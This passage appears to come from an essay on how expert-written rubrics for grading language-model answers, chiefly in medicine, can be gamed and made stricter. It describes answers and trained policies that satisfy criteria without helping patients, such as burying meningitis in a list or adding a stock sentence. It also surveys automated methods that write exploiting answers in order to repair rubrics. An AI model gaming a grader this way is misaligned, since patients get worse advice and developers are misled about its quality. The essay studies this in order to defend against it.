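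Experts could look for such criteria by asking whether changing an answer only to meet the criterion could leave it no better for the patient. The comparison should be with the same answer before the change, because an answer can meet a good criterion, such as naming meningitis, and still recommend a lethal dose of a painkiller. This applies the earlier question about changing only one feature to rubric criteria.

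For the rubric above, a physician might reply:

| Criterion | How to meet it without helping the patient | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Names meningitis as a possible cause | Put it twelfth in a list of fifteen causes | Names meningitis as the first cause to rule out |
| Tells the patient when to seek urgent care | Write "if your symptoms get worse" | Says that these symptoms need emergency care now |
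| Recommends consulting a health professional | Add a stock sentence | Explains why a routine appointment would be too late |

An answer that has all three faults but uses plain language and makes no false statements scores 20/20 on the original rubric, even though the patient may stay at home after reading it. It scores 2/20 on the stricter version.

Stricter criteria can also reject good answers. For example, an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital may not need to explain why a routine appointment would be too late. Experts should also ask, "Could an answer fail this and be just as good?" Criteria with this fault may be common. In the study by Dixit and Hosseini, five language models classed 55.9% of HealthBench Professional's criteria, by majority vote, as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. But the models often disagreed about which criteria were at fault, so the figure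 is only a rough guide.

Neither question reveals a missing criterion. To find one, experts would have to ask whether an answer could meet the whole rubric and still be bad.

### Reviews that come close

No published study appears to have had human experts put the causal question to each criterion. The nearest is an automated method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, which tests a whole rubric:

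1. A language model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers quality.
3. Another model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.
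4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Across nine sets of answer pairs, the method raised the average share of pairs in which the rubric favoured the better answer from 70.1% to 77.1%. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

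When the model only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer, the average fell to 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets the revised rubrics did worse than the originals. If this applies to people, physicians should write an answer that exploits a criterion instead of imagining one. But Yang and colleagues used models at every step, and a judge that doesn't recognise a wrong dose as a defect won't repair the rubric.

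Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow a measure from educational testing. A panel of N experts says whether each criterion is essential, and if n of them say yes,

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Four votes out of five give a score of 0.6. Criteria that the researchers deliberately made easy to game scored much lower, so the measure detects some of the same faults as the causal question. It could still miss others. For example, a panel might unanimously call advice about urgent care essential, even though a response could satisfy the grader with just the phrase "if your symptoms get worse".

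The same study compared these ratings with the weights in expert-written rubrics for office and programming tasks. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, criteria that the panel rated as less essential tended to carry more points. The panel consisted of personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so the panel may have been wrong rather than the human experts who wrote the rubrics.

Language models cannot yet reliably replace experts in this kind of review. When Dixit and Hosseini had five models check whether HealthBench Professional's rubrics could be gamed, the share they flagged ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%.

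### The case for rubrics as they are

A physician can write a rubric without learning what a common effect is. In the workshop on online consultations, 20 people worked for two and a half hours and didn't have time to finish their causal graphs. But rubrics can also be expensive. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal test, paid experts about $154,000 to write reference answers and rubrics for 872 tasks, or $177 per task. A rubric is cheaper than a graph for one question, but a graph about chest pain could cover thousands of questions.

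Rubrics can also be specific to a single question. A physician can require an urgent-care warning for one question but not for another, whereas a causal graph would need an extra variable or a separate version for each context.

Rubrics written by experts can also make grading more accurate. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving a language model the rubric raised the correlation between its grades and those of human experts from 0.204 to 0.627. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for grading without a rubric. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with the strong grader also raised the policy's HealthBench score by almost half, even with imperfect machine-written rubrics.

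Rubrics are easy to read and revise. If a policy starts adding a stock sentence to every answer, developers can see which criterion rewards it, and a physician can rewrite that criterion the same day. Correcting a trained reward model usually takes new data and another training run.

Experts can be asked the causal question as part of this process without drawing a full causal graph. At one minute per criterion, a physician could review HealthBench Professional in about 19 hours. HealthBench would take about 810 hours, so it would make sense to have a language model first write answers that exploit the criteria, then ask physicians to judge only those that get full marks.
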